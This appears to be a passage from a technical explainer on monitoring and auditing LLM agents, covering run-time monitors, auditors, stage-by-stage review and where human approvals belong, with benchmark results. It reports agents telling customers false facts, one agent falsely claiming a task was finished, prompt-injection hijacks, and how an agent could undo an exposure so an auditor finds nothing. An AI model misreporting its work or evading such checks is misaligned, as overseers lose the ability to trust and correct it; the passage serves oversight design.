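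Many of the rejected runs, which the paper calls "corrupt successes", involved a false statement rather than a forbidden action. In one, Kimi-K2-Thinking changed a booking correctly but told the customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 rejected successes in the airline tasks by hand. Only 50 included a failure to follow the company's rules, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. The range of 27% to 78% therefore overstates how often agents' actions broke a rule, although a false departure time can harm a customer just as much.

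The review confirmed 124 of the 131 rejections, or 95%, so false alarms hardly affect the airline results. But it didn't cover the successes the judge accepted, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. Nobody reviewed all the retail cases by hand, and GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as other models' runs. The all-or-nothing rule also counts an unanswered question as severely as an unauthorized refund.

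Some cases exposed faults in the test. In one, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent correctly refused and found a new flight instead, and the customer agreed to book it. But the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. It received full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have failed, because the test treated any change to the database as an error.

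### Monitors that follow a run

A run-time monitor checks rules while the agent is working. For each rule, it reports "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". It reports "satisfied" or "violated" only when nothing later in the run could change that verdict.

| Rule | Can the monitor report a violation before the run ends? | Can it report success before the run ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders never read the records | Yes, at the first exposure | No |
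| A test restore eventually succeeds | No | Yes, once it succeeds |
| No switch until there is an approval | Yes, at an early switch | Yes, once there is an approval |
| The agent closes every temporary account it opens | No | No |

The last rule stays undecided because the agent can always close an open account later or open another one. Elkoussy and Perez check rules like this only after the run has finished.

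*MENTOR* (2026) instead handles such duties by treating task completion as an action, a call named "done", with rules about what must happen before it. A monitor could then block "done" while an account is still open. This doesn't help if the agent runs out of time before calling "done". MENTOR's rules also cover the order of tool calls and the values the agent may pass to them. It can send the agent a message about the problem or prevent the model from writing the forbidden call. It uses a language model to interpret tasks and results written in ordinary language, so it can still fail when that model labels something incorrectly.

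*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) models an agent as a language model, a program that runs its tools, and a runtime that carries calls and results between them. Every tool call goes through the runtime, so a monitor there can examine each call before the tool runs.

To check "not E", the company should monitor access settings as well as tool calls, because a default setting in the new database could make the records readable without any call that mentions access. Checking the settings whenever they change would catch even a one-step exposure, which an inspection every 40 steps could miss.

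### What happens when a monitor intervenes

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks with rules about the order, number and content of tool calls. In one setting, the monitor blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. In the other, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows the average compliance score (the weighted share of rules the agent followed) for four of the models.

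| Model | No monitor | Block and warn | End after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models, while ending the run gave the worst result for four. Agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so most violations were evidently mistakes they could correct. A warning that the agent can override would be much weaker protection against deliberate misconduct.

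Correct answers were poor evidence of compliance here too. Without a monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of these violations may have been harmless, because the rules came from a single correct run of each task, and agents sometimes made calls in parallel that the correct run made one after another.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If a monitor ends the database agent's run when half the traffic has moved, customers may be writing to two databases at once. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that whether to block, warn, roll back or call a person depends on the task. The database agent's monitor should check the approval before the switch starts. After that, a violation should trigger a tested procedure for moving the traffic back.

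### Why existing records are a poor test of monitors

A monitor can only use what the record contains. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran an existing temporal-logic monitor on recorded runs from three safety test suites. Their five rules required approval before any action that deletes data, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device.

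The monitor raised an alarm on 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a suite that tests whether text planted in emails and other material can hijack an agent. In 52% of the attacks, the alarm came before the last harmful call, usually by one call. But the monitor also raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

These results provide little evidence about temporal logic, because none of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contained an approval. They couldn't have, because the user sends one message at the start and can't respond to a proposal. Every risky action therefore broke a rule, and a simple list of risky actions would have raised the same alarms. The other two test suites contained eight approvals in 1,054 records, and none of the three suites recorded the time of each action.

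τ-bench has a more suitable design, with an average of seven user messages per run. Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals that followed a proposal and preceded the change, and found them in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. Agents changed data in 88.7% of the runs, and the rules required them to get confirmation first. About 41% of the runs with a change therefore had no approval that the search could recognize. Some of those users may have agreed in words that the search missed.

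More specific rules reduce false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "every transfer needs an approval" with "the recipient must already appear in the account's records". False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70% of attacks. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless runs by different models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

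### Auditors that read the environment

A monitor that reads only messages may accept an agent's false report that it has finished. Several recent systems use a separate auditor that inspects the environment instead. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three language-model agents:

1. A manager picks the next subtask and writes down the conditions for completing it.
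2. An executor does the subtask and reports what it did.
3. An auditor inspects the resulting files, programs and screens with tools that can't change them. It sees the executor's report but not its actions or reasoning.
4. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

If anything relevant changes during the audit, the system records a violation and the manager can't use that audit to mark anything complete. The loop can also protect evidence that a later step would destroy. In one task, the agent had to take screenshots of a spreadsheet's errors before repairing them. An agent working alone started the repair too early, but the manager kept the screenshots on its list until the executor had taken them.

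The three-agent loop raised the success rate of the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose tasks combine graphical programs with the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ma and colleagues didn't test the loop without the auditor, so the auditor's share of the gain is unknown. Splitting the task and starting each subtask with a fresh context probably helped too. The auditor used 19% to 38% of the loop's tokens.

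This design protects against false reports, but the detour argument still applies within each round. An executor can work for up to 30 minutes, and the system discards the log of its actions afterwards. If the executor exposed the records and then restored the settings, the auditor would probably find nothing wrong. A company using such a loop should keep the full log and run a monitor on it.

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) gives better evidence about the checking. The system marks each requirement as pending, verified or invalidated, and only a verifier can change the mark. The "invalidated" mark is useful for conditions that stop holding, such as M after a customer edits a record. In one task, the agent had to fill in 21 cities in a spreadsheet but claimed to be finished after eight. The verifier rejected the claim, and the agent then completed the table.

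Wu and colleagues compared this verifier, which can read files and program settings, with one that only saw screenshots, using 354 finished runs. The added access raised the share of real successes that the verifier recognized from 67% to 81%. The share of accepted runs that were real successes stayed about the same, so the verifier also accepted more failures. The published scores imply that about 28% of the runs it accepted had failed, which is too many for an audit of anything important.

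In a further 100 cases where the two verifiers disagreed during a run, the one that read the environment was right in 63, the one that used screenshots was right in 31, and six were unclear. The screenshots helped when a file check was out of date or tested the wrong thing, so using both verifiers is better than relying on either alone. Verifier errors were the main cause of 30% of 83 failed runs examined. In some of these, the verifier didn't detect that a later action had undone earlier work.

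### Reviewing a run stage by stage

An auditor can also read everything the agent did between two milestones. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model proposes several plans for the task, and the program keeps the milestones that appear in most of them. It then divides the run into stages, each ending at a milestone.

Simple rules check the stages that seem to be going well. If a stage scores badly or its result is uncertain, a language model reviews the next stage more closely. A very low score also triggers a specialist review of the weak point. The program can stop a run after a dangerous action, a very low score or 16 observations without progress.

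Shi and colleagues measured how clearly the method separated four models' scores. They removed parts of it in turn on 100 tasks from ToolSandbox.

| Version | Separation between models | Steps saved by stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole run | 0.023 | None |
| Full DynSTEER | 0.053 | 12.9% |
| Fixed weights for the aspects of quality | 0.041 | 12.8% |
| Simple rules only | 0.044 | 12.6% |
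| Fixed weights and simple rules only | 0.031 | 12.5% |
| No early stopping | 0.029 | None |

Early stopping contributed the most to the separation between models, but wide separation doesn't prove that the scores are correct. A method that wrongly penalized one model would also separate it from the others. The paper simulated the stops on finished runs but doesn't report how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. This number matters because the program would have stopped 17% to 27% of each model's runs on the full set of ToolSandbox tasks.

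The generated milestones are also an incomplete basis for an audit, because they included only 75% of the dangerous actions in lists written by experts. Reviewing whole stages partly makes up for this, since a reviewer may notice a harmful step that isn't on any list.

### Missing, late and out-of-order checkpoints

The conclusions an auditor can draw from an irregular record depend on why the checkpoint was on the list. The table applies to cases where the agent completed the task.

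| Finding | Landmark, such as N | Mandated checkpoint, such as A |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The checker made a mistake, or the condition is not a landmark | There is no evidence that anyone followed the rule |
| Late | The agent was slow or had to try again | A violation if the rule set a deadline |
| After a step it should precede | The records are wrong, or the order was not necessary | A violation, even if the agent corrects it later |

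A missing approval record doesn't prove that nobody approved the switch, because the check may have crashed or looked in the wrong place. The auditor should first find out whether the check ran, then ask the approver. If the output of a usual step is missing, such as an export file, the auditor can conclude only that the agent took another route.

It is harder to establish the order of two events than to establish that both happened. If the auditor inspects every 40 steps and finds that A and S have both come true since the last inspection, either could have come first. Timestamps help only if the clocks agree. Suppose a manager approves the switch at 10:00 and it happens at 10:01, but the ticket system's clock is two minutes fast. The records will show the approval at 10:02, after the switch. Before accusing anyone of a violation, the auditor should compare the clocks or find a single log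 that contains both events.

DynSTEER gives no credit for a milestone that the agent reaches too early, which makes sense for measuring progress. But an early switch of live traffic is also a violation, so the auditor needs a record of when it happened and how long it lasted, which a score may not show.

### Where a human approval belongs

An approval is most useful when the approver can see the evidence and the agent has not yet done anything irreversible. The specification for the database task requires the approval (A) before the switch (S), but allows it to come before the backup test (B) and the comparison of records (M). Only three of the 12 possible sequences put the approval after both. In the other nine, the manager approves the switch without knowing the result of at least one test. Adding "B before A" and "M before A" to the specification rules out those nine sequences.

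Customers may edit their records after the comparison, while the agent waits for the manager's approval. Freezing the old database until the manager replies would prevent this but could interrupt service for hours. The agent can instead show the manager a recent comparison, get approval, then briefly freeze the old database and compare the records again. It should switch databases only if the second comparison also succeeds.

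The approval should name the exact plan and expire after a set time. Kekatos and colleagues show how a monitor can enforce an expiry with a rule that consent to send data out lasts 24 hours. On logs they wrote for the test, the monitor accepted a transfer 12 hours after consent and rejected one after 48 hours, unless the user had consented again. If the database agent changes its plan after the approval, it should have to ask again, even if the approval is recent.

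Other irreversible steps, such as deleting the old database, need their own approvals. But requiring approval for every risky kind of action would be impractical. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules raised an alarm on 79% of harmless banking runs. A manager who received that many requests would probably stop reading them carefully. It would be better to reserve approvals for irreversible steps and control the rest with permissions and automatic checks.
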